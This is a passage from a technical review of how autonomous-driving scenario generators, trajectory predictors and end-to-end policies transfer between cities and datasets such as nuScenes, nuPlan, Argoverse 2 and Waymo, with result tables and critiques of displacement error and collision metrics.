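| STRIVE | 2.11 m | 5.59 m | 4.0% | 16.2% | 23.2% |
| CTG | 2.51 m | 6.46 m | 5.1% | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| CCDiff | 2.53 m | 6.79 m | 14.1% | 28.3% | 40.2% |
| CTG++ | 3.43 m | 8.15 m | 15.2% | 13.1% | 15.2% |

CounterScene had the lowest displacement error at every horizon and tied with CCDiff for the highest collision rate at 7 seconds. Both results favor it, although its average displacement error was only 9 centimeters lower than STRIVE's.

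The tie between CounterScene and CCDiff, at a 40.2% collision rate after 7 seconds, may not be real. CounterScene's three percentages correspond to 5, 21 and 37 crashes in 92 scenes. CCDiff's 40.2% also fits 92 scenes, but all the other percentages fit 99. CounterScene's total may leave out some scenes in which it found no suitable conflict, and CCDiff's 40.2% may be a copy of CounterScene's. If CounterScene's 37 crashes were counted over all 100 scenes, its rate would be 37%, still well above STRIVE's.

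Every method also caused more collisions on nuPlan than on nuScenes. At 7 seconds, CounterScene's collision rate rose from 18% to 40.2% and STRIVE's from 10% to 23.2%. This is probably partly because the nuPlan scenes were selected for having a potential conflict. Poor transfer could explain another part, because a model that performs badly at an unfamiliar junction may make cars collide by accident. According to the appendix, a collision between the tested vehicle and any road user counts, so an accidental crash with a bystander would raise a method's score for creating danger.

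### How much each method degraded

If CounterScene relies on something universal and the other methods rely on local habits, it should lose less accuracy than they do in the move to nuPlan. The paper doesn't report this loss, but its appendix gives the nuScenes error for every second, so each method's error ratio can be calculated at matching horizons. The last column below is the mean of the 5- and 7-second nuPlan errors divided by the mean nuScenes error from 5 to 7 seconds.

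| Generator | Ratio at 3 s | Ratio at 5 s | Ratio at 7 s | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| CTG | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| CounterScene | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| CTG++ | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| CCDiff | 1.57 | 1.69 | 2.02 | 1.82 |

CounterScene's error grew by a factor of about 1.6 from nuScenes to nuPlan, compared with 1.1 for STRIVE and 1.3 for CTG. At 7 seconds, its error was 77 centimeters lower than STRIVE's on nuScenes but only 9 centimeters lower on nuPlan. CCDiff's error grew more than CounterScene's, by a factor of about 1.8, but the size of that difference is uncertain because three of CCDiff's nuScenes figures at 7 seconds appear to be wrong. They are identical to CounterScene's and include a collision rate of 18%, although CCDiff's rate was 5% at 6 seconds and 9% at 8. At 3 seconds, where the figures don't have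 this problem, the two methods degraded equally.

These ratios are only indicative. Jing and colleagues chose the nuScenes scenes to cover a variety of road layouts and the nuPlan scenes to contain conflicts, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as origin. They also didn't train any of the methods on nuPlan, so the transfer gap is unknown. Harder scenes might explain why every method's error rose, but they don't easily explain the order of the ratios. If harder scenes raised all errors by the same factor, the ratios would be equal. If they added the same distance to each error, CounterScene's and STRIVE's errors would have grown equally, but at 7 seconds CounterScene's grew by 0.87 meters and STRIVE's by 0.19.

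STRIVE may have degraded so little because of where its search starts. In its original design, STRIVE first finds vectors that reproduce the scene's recorded future, then penalizes moving away from them. On nuPlan, that would keep the generated traffic close to what the local drivers did. CounterScene also uses the recorded future, but only to choose the adversary, the conflict point and the arrival times.

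CounterScene still has the lowest error on nuPlan of the five generators. The ratio matters little to a developer choosing on that basis alone, but it does matter for explaining why CounterScene succeeds.

### Is the geometry of a collision universal?

Jing and colleagues argue that other generators overfit to the interaction priors and driving styles of their training data, such as how readily drivers yield in a particular city. They write that CounterScene operates on the "invariant physics of conflict", because two vehicles can collide only if they are in the same place at the same time.

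The physical statement is true, but it also applies to the competing methods. STRIVE's first loss term reduces the distance between two vehicles at the same moment, and so does CTG when its goal is a collision. Geometry defines a collision but doesn't determine which driver would cause one, how often, or whether the other driver would brake in time. In the earlier example of two cities with different yielding rates, the same crash is geometrically possible in both, but the tested vehicle meets a non-yielding driver three times as often in one of them.

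CounterScene still depends on a learned prior. Its guidance overrides the adversary's tendency to wait, but the diffusion model trained on nuScenes fills in the adversary's path between the points that the guidance fixes and generates everyone else's reactions. If the model has learned that drivers brake early for a car that cuts in, they will also brake early in the generated nuPlan scenes, whatever real drivers do there.

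The choice of cities makes the test even less informative about local habits. Boston and Singapore are in both datasets, so half of the nuPlan scenes come from cities where the model had already seen local drivers. In those scenes, much of the loss probably comes from differences in recording, scene selection or the particular streets. Results for Pittsburgh and Las Vegas alone would be more relevant, but the paper doesn't report results by city, even in the appendix, and with 25 scenes each they would be imprecise. No experiment varies yielding while keeping the roads and recording method the same, or measures how often the generated drivers yield.

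A better argument for CounterScene is that it alters only one road user. A method that guides the whole scene can disturb every path, and on unfamiliar data it may move many of them into situations the model has never seen. CounterScene's guidance directly changes only one path, and the others change only in response. This could help keep the rest of the scene plausible in a new city, and it is consistent with the low average error on nuPlan. This argument also doesn't assume anything about what rival methods have learned about yielding.

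*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later generator, gives some support to a narrower version of the geometric claim. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into driving commands by following a learned velocity field. At every step, it corrects the adversary's commands so that the predicted contact point, relative heading and closing speed fit a chosen type of crash, such as a rear-end collision. On nuScenes, the model caused crashes in 8.2% of scenes without guidance, 10.2% with ordinary guidance and 46.4% with these corrections.

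Li and colleagues trained their model on nuScenes and also ran it on nuPlan, where the collision rate rose to 83.1%. Geometric constraints can evidently still produce crashes on unfamiliar data. But the rate for SAFE-SIM, a competing method that uses ordinary guidance, also rose, from 25.8% to 42.1%, so the nuPlan scenes may be easier to turn into crashes. Li and colleagues note that their evaluation doesn't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. It also doesn't test whether the traffic around the crash behaves like local traffic.

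### Distance from the recorded path as a measure of realism

Jing and colleagues use displacement error as their main evidence of realism, arguing that a small error shows the scene changed very little. This is a reasonable check on bystanders, who should have no reason to change their behavior. It is a weak measure of realism for the whole scene, because the method is meant to create an event that did not happen in the recording. A generator that returned the recorded scene unchanged would have zero error but be useless for the test. If the adversary pulls out and the tested vehicle brakes hard, as a real driver would, the braking also increases the error.

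Average displacement error (ADE) is averaged over all road users, which hides most of the change to the adversary's path, the change that matters. Suppose a scene has 20 road users, the adversary averages 12 meters from its recorded path, and the other 19 average 1.5 meters from theirs. The ADE is 2.0 meters, and it would still be 1.7 if the adversary's error were only 6 meters. A method that alters one road user can therefore get a low ADE even if that road user drives unrealistically.

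Li and colleagues report the adversary's error separately. On nuScenes, their own method's error was 12.0 meters for the adversary and 5.9 meters for all road users, while STRIVE's was 15.9 and 6.8 meters. The adversary figures include only scenes that ended in a crash, so the two averages don't cover the same scenes, but the difference is large. The numbers also depend heavily on the experimental setup. Jing and colleagues report an eight-second ADE of 2.3 meters for STRIVE on the same dataset, about a third of the 6.8 meters Li and colleagues found.

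CounterScene's choice of target may also lower its error. The conflict point lies midway between the closest points of the two recorded paths, so when those paths cross or nearly touch, the guidance pulls the adversary toward a place it actually went, and only the timing has to change much. This may be a good way to make a plausible crash, but it gives CounterScene information about the recorded future that a generator normally has to predict.

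By other measures, a generator can do better on the new dataset than on the one it was trained on. Li and colleagues compared the bystanders' accelerations and jerk with those of real traffic. The traffic from their nuScenes-trained model deviated less from real traffic on nuPlan (0.33) than on nuScenes (0.78), whereas all five methods in Jing and colleagues' test had higher displacement errors on nuPlan. Label noise might contribute to the difference.

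Jing and colleagues also count hard braking, which they interpret as a sign that the tested vehicle recognized a real threat. CounterScene had the highest rate at 3 seconds, 17.6%, when few of its scenes had ended in a crash. But the formula in the appendix covers all road users and multiplies the size of the acceleration, which is never negative, by the cosine of the road user's heading. As printed, it would never count a car facing one way along a street as braking hard, and it would count a car facing the other way whenever its speed changed sharply. The software may use a different formula, but rates computed with the published one can't show that the tested vehicle was reacting to danger.

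Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, comparing generated crashes with real ones. They used reconstructed paths from real crashes and divided each crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding. In the real crashes, drivers braked harder as the impact approached. In STRIVE's crashes, the vehicles showed little emergency response and mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. The learned prior kept their motion smooth, but it contained no examples of how people behave just before a crash.

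Peng and colleagues did not test CounterScene, but it might have the same weakness. In one example from Jing and colleagues, the guidance suppresses the braking of a car behind the tested vehicle, and the car hits the vehicle at high speed. A distracted driver might do exactly that, so the crash is possible. Only crash records can show whether such crashes appear in realistic proportions. The records that Peng and colleagues used are American, so they may not show how drivers in Singapore behave in the seconds before a collision.

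## Separating the effect of the city from the effect of the dataset

Wu and colleagues' transfer test of SMART changed the cities, maps, labels and scene selection at once, so it can't show how much of the performance loss came from differences in how people drive. Researchers have tested trajectory predictors on many pairs of datasets and on pairs of cities within one dataset, which helps separate the effect of the city from that of the dataset.

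*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that random lane segments from Argoverse 2 differ clearly in length and curvature from those in Waymo, because the datasets' makers generate their maps differently. A predictor that has learned where lane segments usually end could therefore make errors on a new dataset even if the streets and drivers were the same.

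The effect of a dataset can easily be mistaken for an effect of geography. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained a model to predict how traffic scenes develop and measured its error on Argoverse 2. The average error was 0.273 after training on 63,000 nuPlan scenes and 0.228 after training on a 63,000-scene mix of nuPlan and Argoverse 2. Jaiswal attributes the 16.5% improvement to geographic diversity. But the Argoverse 2 scenes in the mix also share the test data's sensors, labeling and scene selection. In addition, nuPlan alone already covers cities in two countries.

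### One format for three datasets

UniTraj, a framework by Feng and colleagues, equalizes history lengths and the spacing of map points. It also cuts every clip to eight seconds, with ten positions per second, and drops information that only some datasets supply, such as road height and vehicle size. It then shifts and rotates each scene to put the predicted car at the origin. In the main experiments, the predictors received two seconds of history and a map with a radius of 100 meters, and predicted the next six seconds of motion for vehicles only.

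Several differences between the datasets remain after UniTraj converts them. Adding points between the original ones can make a coarse map look as dense as a fine one, but it can't restore a curve that the original points missed. nuScenes has only two labels per second, so most positions in a converted track are estimates. UniTraj also keeps each dataset's choice of scenes and of the cars to predict.

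The error measure in Feng and colleagues' main results is called brier-minFDE:

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

The predictor outputs six paths, and p is the probability it assigned to the one that ends closest to the recorded endpoint. If that path ends 2 meters away and had a probability of 0.3, the score is 2 + (1 − 0.3)² = 2.49. Large differences between scores come almost entirely from distance.

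They trained three predictors on each dataset and tested them on all three. These are the scores for MTR, the largest of the predictors:

| Trained on | Training paths | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

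The nuScenes model does very badly on Waymo data, with a transfer gap of 5.25 (7.38 − 2.13), while the Waymo model's gap on nuScenes data is only 0.24. The other two predictors, Wayformer and AutoBot, show the same asymmetry. For all three, Waymo is the best source dataset and nuScenes the worst.

The gap of 0.24 makes the transfer from Waymo look easier than it is. It is the difference between a model trained on 1.8 million paths and a local model that was trained on 32,000 and is not very good. Training MTR on all three datasets, including nuScenes, lowers its error on nuScenes to 2.27, which is 0.83 better than the Waymo model.

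To remove the effect of size, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 random samples from each dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |

The ranking of the sources stays the same with equal-sized samples, so dataset size alone can't explain it. But size did account for some of the asymmetry. AutoBot's gap was 0.37 from Waymo to nuScenes and 4.42 from nuScenes to Waymo with the full datasets, compared with 1.04 and 3.66 with equal-sized samples.

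Feng and colleagues attribute the rest to diversity. The share of paths that turn left or right is about twice as large in Waymo. They also measured the distance between the end of each recorded path and the end predicted by a Kalman filter, which here extrapolates the car's past motion. About 24% of Waymo's paths fall in the category that is easiest to predict, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. Much of this difference probably comes from how Waymo's makers selected scenes.

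But a larger share of turns can't explain the whole loss. On nuScenes itself, the nuScenes-trained MTR had an error of 2.58 for straight paths, 4.82 for right turns and 4.85 for left turns. If it predicted Waymo's turns equally well, even a test of only left turns would give an error of about 4.85, far below 7.38. Only right U-turns had a higher error (8.13), and they are very rare. The same kinds of maneuver must therefore be harder for this model in the Waymo data. Faster cars, sharper turns, unfamiliar map lines, different labels and different drivers could all contribute.

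### When harmonizing adds a difference

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, standardized Argoverse 2 and Waymo more strictly. They gave every predictor five seconds of history, asked for the next 4.1 seconds, limited the maps to lane segments and crosswalks, and scored one road user per clip. One of their predictors, EP-Q, is a small network that represents paths and lanes as polynomials. Its average displacement errors in meters, when it could offer only one path, follow from the scores and losses they report:

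| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 | 1.139 |
| Waymo | 1.464 | 0.821 |

The Waymo-trained model's error rose by 0.643 meters (78%) when tested on Argoverse 2, while the Argoverse-trained model's error fell slightly when tested on Waymo. The authors had expected training on Waymo, the larger dataset, to make predictors more robust.

The transferred EP-Q model is 0.30 meters worse than a locally trained model on Argoverse 2 and 0.32 meters worse on Waymo. Because these gaps are nearly equal, the large difference between the two transfer directions comes mostly from Argoverse 2 being harder to predict in this setup, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the Argoverse version was trained to predict six seconds ahead, not 4.1.

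Part of the difference in difficulty may come from the harmonization itself. Waymo's task originally gave predictors about one second of history. With five seconds, the turn or sudden braking that made a scene interesting may already be over when the prediction starts. Yao and colleagues checked this by comparing recorded movements with a baseline of driving straight at constant speed, and found that the movements varied less around it after five seconds of history than after 1.1. Making the history lengths equal removed one difference between the datasets but also made Waymo's task easier.

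They also suspect label noise, which they had earlier found to be lower in Waymo than in Argoverse 2. They conclude that they can't yet isolate either cause and suggest experiments with known amounts of noise.

### Changing only the city

Changing the city within nuPlan avoids most of these problems. Besides the Boston and Singapore versions of AutoBot, Feng and colleagues trained one on Pittsburgh data. These are the brier-minFDE scores of all three:

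| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained in Boston does worse in Pittsburgh (transfer gap 1.7), where traffic also keeps right, than in Singapore (1.3), where it keeps left. Which side traffic drives on therefore can't fully explain the transfer gaps, and it isn't the main cause for this model.

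The side of the road people drive on may still matter. Feng and colleagues note that the Singapore-trained model has the worst average, which they expected because it learned from left-hand traffic. The four transfers that change the driving side have an average gap of about 1.6, while the two between Boston and Pittsburgh average 1.1. This suggests that changing sides adds about 0.5 to the gap. But the estimate rests on six gaps and a single left-hand city, so it could equally reflect something else about Singapore.

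Pittsburgh is the outlier in this table. Models trained in other cities do badly there, but the Pittsburgh model loses only 0.5 in Boston. Leaving a city out of training also hurt Vasudevan and colleagues' planner most in Pittsburgh. The city's left-turn custom is probably too rare to explain a difference this large. If it affected one path in 50, each of those paths would have to end about 85 meters further off to raise the average by 1.7. The cause must be something that affects many paths, such as typical speeds, street shapes or how drivers accelerate.

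The six gaps between cities average 1.45, only slightly less than the 1.76 average for the six gaps between datasets in AutoBot's equal-size test. City differences alone can evidently cause large losses, even when the equipment and labeling stay nearly the same. The difference between the two averages doesn't measure recording shift, because the cities and sample sizes also differ. With only 10,000 samples, a predictor may also overfit to its home city and lose more elsewhere than a better-trained one would.

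Zong and colleagues ran into the opposite problem when they trained predictors on nuPlan and tested them on nuScenes. Both datasets cover Boston and Singapore, so the team trained only on Pittsburgh data to keep the test cities unseen. Their AutoBot reached 3.43 on nuScenes, while the one Feng and colleagues trained on nuScenes reached 3.36. The two papers may have used different test clips, but a gap this close to zero is hard to reconcile with the losses of 0.5 and 1.4 when a Pittsburgh-trained AutoBot was tested on Boston and Singapore within nuPlan. The most likely reason is that the nuScenes training set is small, which makes the model trained on it a weak baseline.

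Neither group reports training a generator on nuPlan's Boston data and testing it on nuScenes scenes from Boston. The shared cities also make this test possible, and it would be useful because the city would stay the same while the recording and scene selection changed.

SMART did poorly as a predictor in Zong and colleagues' tests, scoring 4.51 on nuScenes compared with Wayformer's 3.30. They attribute this to its tokens losing fine details of motion. SMART's displacement error had also risen sharply in Wu and colleagues' own transfer test. Without scores for a locally trained SMART, it is impossible to tell how much of the error came from the transfer.

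### Germany and California

*Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer et al., 2025) studies driving in two countries using the same test vehicles. Its L4 dataset contains 274 hours of driving around Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California, stored in the Argoverse 2 format. The paper uses QCNet, a predictor near the top of the Argoverse 2 leaderboard.

Performance dropped more in transfer from Argoverse to L4 than in transfer from L4 to Argoverse. The L4-trained model had a brier-minFDE of 1.54 on Argoverse 2, which was 0.32 worse than the locally trained model's 1.22. The Argoverse-trained model scored 1.99 on L4, which was 0.70 worse than the local model's 1.29.

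The datasets share a file format but differ in many other ways. L4 includes rural roads and highways with speeds of up to 150 km/h, while Argoverse 2 focuses on city centers, with speeds of up to about 70 km/h. Higher speed alone makes position errors larger. If a model misjudges a car's speed by 5%, its predicted position after six seconds is off by about 6 meters at 70 km/h and 12.5 meters at 150 km/h. L4 also has many more roundabouts. In one example, the Argoverse-trained model struggled to keep its predicted paths on the road in a roundabout, which is a failure to handle the layout and not evidence about German drivers. The scenes in Argoverse 2 were selected for being interesting, whereas Demmler and colleagues did not select scenes this way, and the two maps divide lanes into segments differently.

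They then split L4 by country, which holds the recording method nearly constant:

| Trained in | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Sunnyvale | 2.42 | 1.35 |
| Both | 1.32 | 1.17 |

The Stuttgart model did slightly better in Sunnyvale than the Sunnyvale model. Both models' closest paths ended an average of 0.71 meters from the recorded endpoint, so the small advantage came from assigning better probabilities. For the Sunnyvale model in Stuttgart, the gap was 1.08.

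A difference in driving culture should hurt both models, although not necessarily by the same amount. Demmler and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the amount and variety of the data. The Sunnyvale part is smaller and contains more highway driving, while the Stuttgart part balances urban and rural roads. They conclude that a model trained in one country can perform adequately in another, which seems correct for these two places, where traffic keeps right.

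Adding the Sunnyvale recordings to the Stuttgart ones reduced the error in Sunnyvale from 1.30 to 1.17, so local data are still useful. The improvement of 0.13 is a rough estimate of the effect of what the Stuttgart data lacked, including both local roads and local driving habits. A larger Sunnyvale dataset might have reduced the error further.

Demmler and colleagues also gave QCNet speed limits, stop lines and yield lines, and its error on L4 stayed between 1.29 and 1.30. These models trained and tested in the same places, where they could learn the effects of a yield line from how cars moved near it. In a new city, the map might be the only source of that information. The experiment didn't test this case, so it doesn't show whether predictors need formal rules in their maps there.

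In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) compare the same two countries using drone recordings from three sites in Germany and one in San Francisco. They trained ScePT, which jointly predicts the motion of road users in each interacting group. On San Francisco vehicles, the average displacement error over four seconds was 0.15 meters for a model trained only on Munich data and 0.18 meters for one trained on data from all three German sites. Adding San Francisco data to the German data reduced the error to 0.11 meters.

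The sites share a recording method, so this comparison is fairly clean, but each site is a single location. A model trained on San Francisco data is tested on the same intersection it was trained on, so the 7-centimeter improvement may have little to do with American driving. San Francisco also has only 211 scenarios after filtering, and only a tenth of each site's scenarios go into the validation set.

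The Munich model was also nearly as accurate on nuScenes as one trained on nuScenes (errors of 0.60 and 0.59 meters), despite the change from drone to car recordings and from Germany to Boston and Singapore. But training on both datasets reduced the error to 0.33 meters, so the model trained only on nuScenes was far from the best achievable. A small transfer gap may only mean that both models have seen too little data.

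### Predicting transfer from scene embeddings

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, asked whether a measure of similarity between two datasets can predict how well a model transfers between them. They converted 24 datasets to a common format and trained one network on all of them. For each road user, the network compresses past movement, nearby traffic and, where available, the map into 32 numbers called an *embedding*, from which it must reconstruct the past and predict the future. Road users in similar situations should therefore get similar embeddings.

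For each dataset, they calculated the mean and covariance of the embeddings and treated the result as a Gaussian distribution. They compared these distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(target ‖ source) = E[ log p_target(z) − log p_source(z) ], with z drawn from p_target

Here z is an embedding. The divergence is large when the target often contains situations that are rare in the source. Situations that occur only in the source matter much less, so swapping the source and target can change the divergence greatly. It is 358 with nuScenes as the target and Waymo as the source, and 36,602 with the roles reversed. This matches the asymmetry in Feng and colleagues' results, where the Waymo-trained MTR did well on nuScenes but the nuScenes-trained MTR did badly on Waymo.

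Westny and colleagues then trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, for a total of 552 transfers. The rank correlation between divergence and displacement error over three seconds was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the transfers in the same order. The difference in average speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the error. Much of the loss in accuracy thus follows from differences between datasets in how fast road users move.

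The correlation probably overstates how well the method distinguishes between similar driving datasets. Five of the 24 datasets contain only pedestrians, and it is easy to guess without an embedding that a model trained on them will fail on a highway. The error also includes how hard each target is for any model, because it isn't a transfer gap.

The method seems useful for choosing training data. For 83% of the targets, the source with the lowest divergence was among the three that transferred best. The source with the closest average speed was among the best three for 38% of the targets, and the largest dataset was for 21%.

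The embedding can't show what caused a poor transfer, because it mixes road layout, behavior and recording method. Three highway datasets from Germany lie close together, which Westny and colleagues think probably reflects regional driving patterns. But all three also consist of drone recordings from a road network with unusually high speeds. A Chinese highway dataset, also filmed by drone, lies closest to two American ones filmed with fixed cameras. These three datasets all contain a lot of slow, congested traffic, which in this case seems to matter more than the country or the type of camera.

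## Driving policies sent to a new city

A driving policy that fails in a new city may hit something, not just make a bad forecast as a trajectory predictor would. Researchers who move policies between cities therefore usually report collisions as well as displacement errors. Many recent policies are *end-to-end*, meaning that one network turns camera images into a planned path. For these policies, a new city also brings unfamiliar buildings, signs and lighting. These can make the policy less accurate, but they would not affect the scenario generators discussed so far, which work from maps and tracks.

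### Boston and Singapore through cameras

In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) split nuScenes by city. They trained some policies on 2.1 hours of driving in Boston and others on 1.7 hours in Singapore, then tested each policy in both cities without adapting it. All the policies use the LAW planner, which outputs a three-second path for the automated vehicle. The test is open-loop, so a collision means the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

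The policies differ in their *backbone*, the part of the network that converts images into features. The standard backbone, a Swin Transformer, was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With this backbone, the Boston-trained policy's average error rose from 0.60 meters in Boston to 5.86 in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. The Singapore-trained policy's error rose only from 0.87 meters in Singapore to 1.11 in Boston, and its collision rate from 0.58% to 0.62%. The transfer gap, which is how much larger a transferred policy's error is than that of a policy trained in the test city, is about 5 meters in Singapore and 0.5 in Boston.

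Naeinian and colleagues suggest that policies trained on right-hand traffic learn a structure that does not fit Singapore. But both transfers change the driving side, so this alone doesn't explain why one gap is ten times the other. Nor does the amount of data, since the Boston policy had more. The variety of the data might explain it, because the Singapore scenes in nuScenes come from three districts, while the Boston scenes come from the Seaport area (*CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

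Driving side also makes it hard to explain how the error grew over time. The Boston-trained policy's error in Singapore was 3.55 meters at one second, 5.88 at two and 8.14 at three. Researchers using nuScenes often average the errors at every half-second step up to each of these times. Under that convention, a constant speed error of 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) would give 3.5, 5.9 and 8.2 meters, almost exactly the reported figures. A policy that drifted toward the wrong side of the road would start with a small error, but this one seems to have planned the wrong speed from the first half-second.

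### Other backbones reverse the asymmetry

Naeinian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 other backbones. All of them are self-supervised, which means that they learned from images without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of a picture. Some learned from ImageNet and others from nuScenes itself. A *frozen* backbone then stays fixed while the policy trains, and a *fine-tuned* one keeps learning. These are the average errors in meters for the Swin backbone and five of the others:

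| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, ImageNet | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square images, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 3.93 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
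| DINOv2, ImageNet, frozen | 1.53 | 3.76 | 3.70 | 3.81 |

The asymmetry between the two cities changes with the backbone, whether it is fine-tuned, and the shape of the input images. With the fine-tuned ImageNet version of I-JEPA, Boston is the harder target, and freezing the same backbone cuts the error there from 5.60 meters to 0.78. Among the I-JEPA backbones that learned from nuScenes, the Singapore-trained policy transfers well with square images and the Boston-trained policy with wide ones, although image shape has nothing to do with how people drive in either city. Naeinian and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

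Equipment can't account for the large losses, because the cars in both cities carried the same sensors. A change of driving side also isn't enough to cause failure by itself. One large network, started from random weights and trained only on Singapore data, had an error of only 0.68 meters in Boston. Two smaller networks trained the same way had errors of about 3.8 meters there, so the outcome depended heavily on the network.

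Low error in a policy's home city doesn't guarantee low error in a new one either. Five of the policies had errors between 0.59 and 0.63 meters in Boston, but between 3.61 and 5.87 meters in Singapore. The study can't show how much local driving style contributed to the increase, because the roads, the scenery and the side of the road people drive on also changed.

### Error ratios that hide a failed policy

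A policy with large errors in every city can still have an error ratio near 1, which suggests almost perfect transfer. The DINOv2 policy trained in Singapore has a ratio of 1.03, but its error is 3.70 meters in Singapore and 3.81 meters in Boston. The transfer gap of 2.3 meters shows the problem, because the same design trained in Boston has an error of only 1.53 meters there.

All six DINOv2 versions trained in Singapore had errors between 3.73 and 3.83 meters in Boston. This narrow range suggests that they all plan roughly the same path, whatever the images contain.

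The transfer gap can be misleading too. The I-JEPA policy with wide images has the lowest Boston-to-Singapore error in the study, 0.95 meters, and Naeinian and colleagues highlight its error ratio of 1.20. The same design trained in Singapore has an error of 2.50 meters there, so the transfer gap is −1.55 meters. The Singapore version probably didn't train properly, since a policy trained in Boston is unlikely to have learned Singapore's streets better than one trained on them. Measured against the best Singapore-trained policy in the study, which has an error of 0.70 meters, the gap is a plausible 0.25 meters.

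There are other reasons to be cautious about the 1.20 ratio. Naeinian and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the target city when they pretrained this backbone on nuScenes, so it may have learned from images of Singapore. Their supplement also lists the policy's Boston error as 1.38 meters instead of 0.79, which would make the ratio 0.69. For several other backbones pretrained on nuScenes, the supplement lists the same errors in-city and cross-city, which looks like a copying mistake.

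A different policy lost far less between the same two cities. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained SparseDrive only on Boston data and tested it in each Singapore district:

| Tested in | Error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
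| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

SparseDrive's error roughly doubled, while the error of the standard LAW policy grew almost tenfold, so a move from Boston to Singapore does not generally increase error tenfold. However, SparseDrive's collision rate rose 51-fold in Holland Village, compared with 19-fold for LAW in Singapore as a whole, although LAW's final rate was twelve times higher. The 51-fold figure is very imprecise because SparseDrive's initial rate was only 0.01%. Rounding alone means that the true increase could be anywhere from 34-fold to 102-fold.

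The three districts have the same driving side and traffic laws, yet the collision rate is five times higher in Holland Village than in Queenstown. Fang and colleagues also tested the policy on Singapore scenes with strong interactions between road users. Its displacement error there was 0.84 meters, lower than in any of the three districts overall, but its collision rate was 1.15%, higher than in any of them. Displacement error is evidently a poor guide to danger in the scenes where yielding and gap acceptance matter most.

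### CityTransfer-Bench

Qian and colleagues turned the city split into a benchmark. CityTransfer-Bench trains models on nuScenes data from Singapore and tests them in Boston on detecting objects, labeling the ground around the car from camera images, and planning a path. Each task has its own model, and the planner is UniAD. For comparison, Qian and colleagues also trained each model on both cities:

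| Task and measure | Trained on Singapore only | Trained on both cities |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, average precision out of 100 | 10.2 | 16.5 |
| Ground labeling, overlap with the correct labels out of 100 | 43.5 | 76.0 |
| Planning, average error | 1.05 m | 0.87 m |
| Planning, collision rate | 0.44% | 0.37% |

Planning got worse by much less than the two perception tasks. Its error was 20% higher without Boston data, while the overlap score for ground labeling fell by 43%. One likely reason is that a car's next three seconds depend heavily on its current speed and heading, which help a planner in any city. The comparison doesn't show that UniAD can plan well with poor perception, because the detection and labeling scores come from other models.

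The differences also overstate the effect of geography, because the models trained on both cities had more than twice as much data (28,130 samples versus 12,435). A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of data from Singapore and from the two cities combined. The benchmark also tests only transfer from Singapore to Boston, the direction in which LAW didn't collapse. There, UniAD's error of 1.05 meters is close to the standard LAW policy's 1.11 meters.

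### Four cities on NAVSIM

Naeinian and colleagues also trained policies on NAVSIM, which covers nuPlan's four cities. They used TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar. NAVSIM scores each plan with the *predictive driver model score* (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × [5 (EP + TTC) + 2C] / 12

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids collisions for which it would be at fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. Because the formula multiplies by them, a zero on either makes the whole score zero. EP stands for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. These are the scores as percentages, with a standard backbone called ResNet34:

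| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
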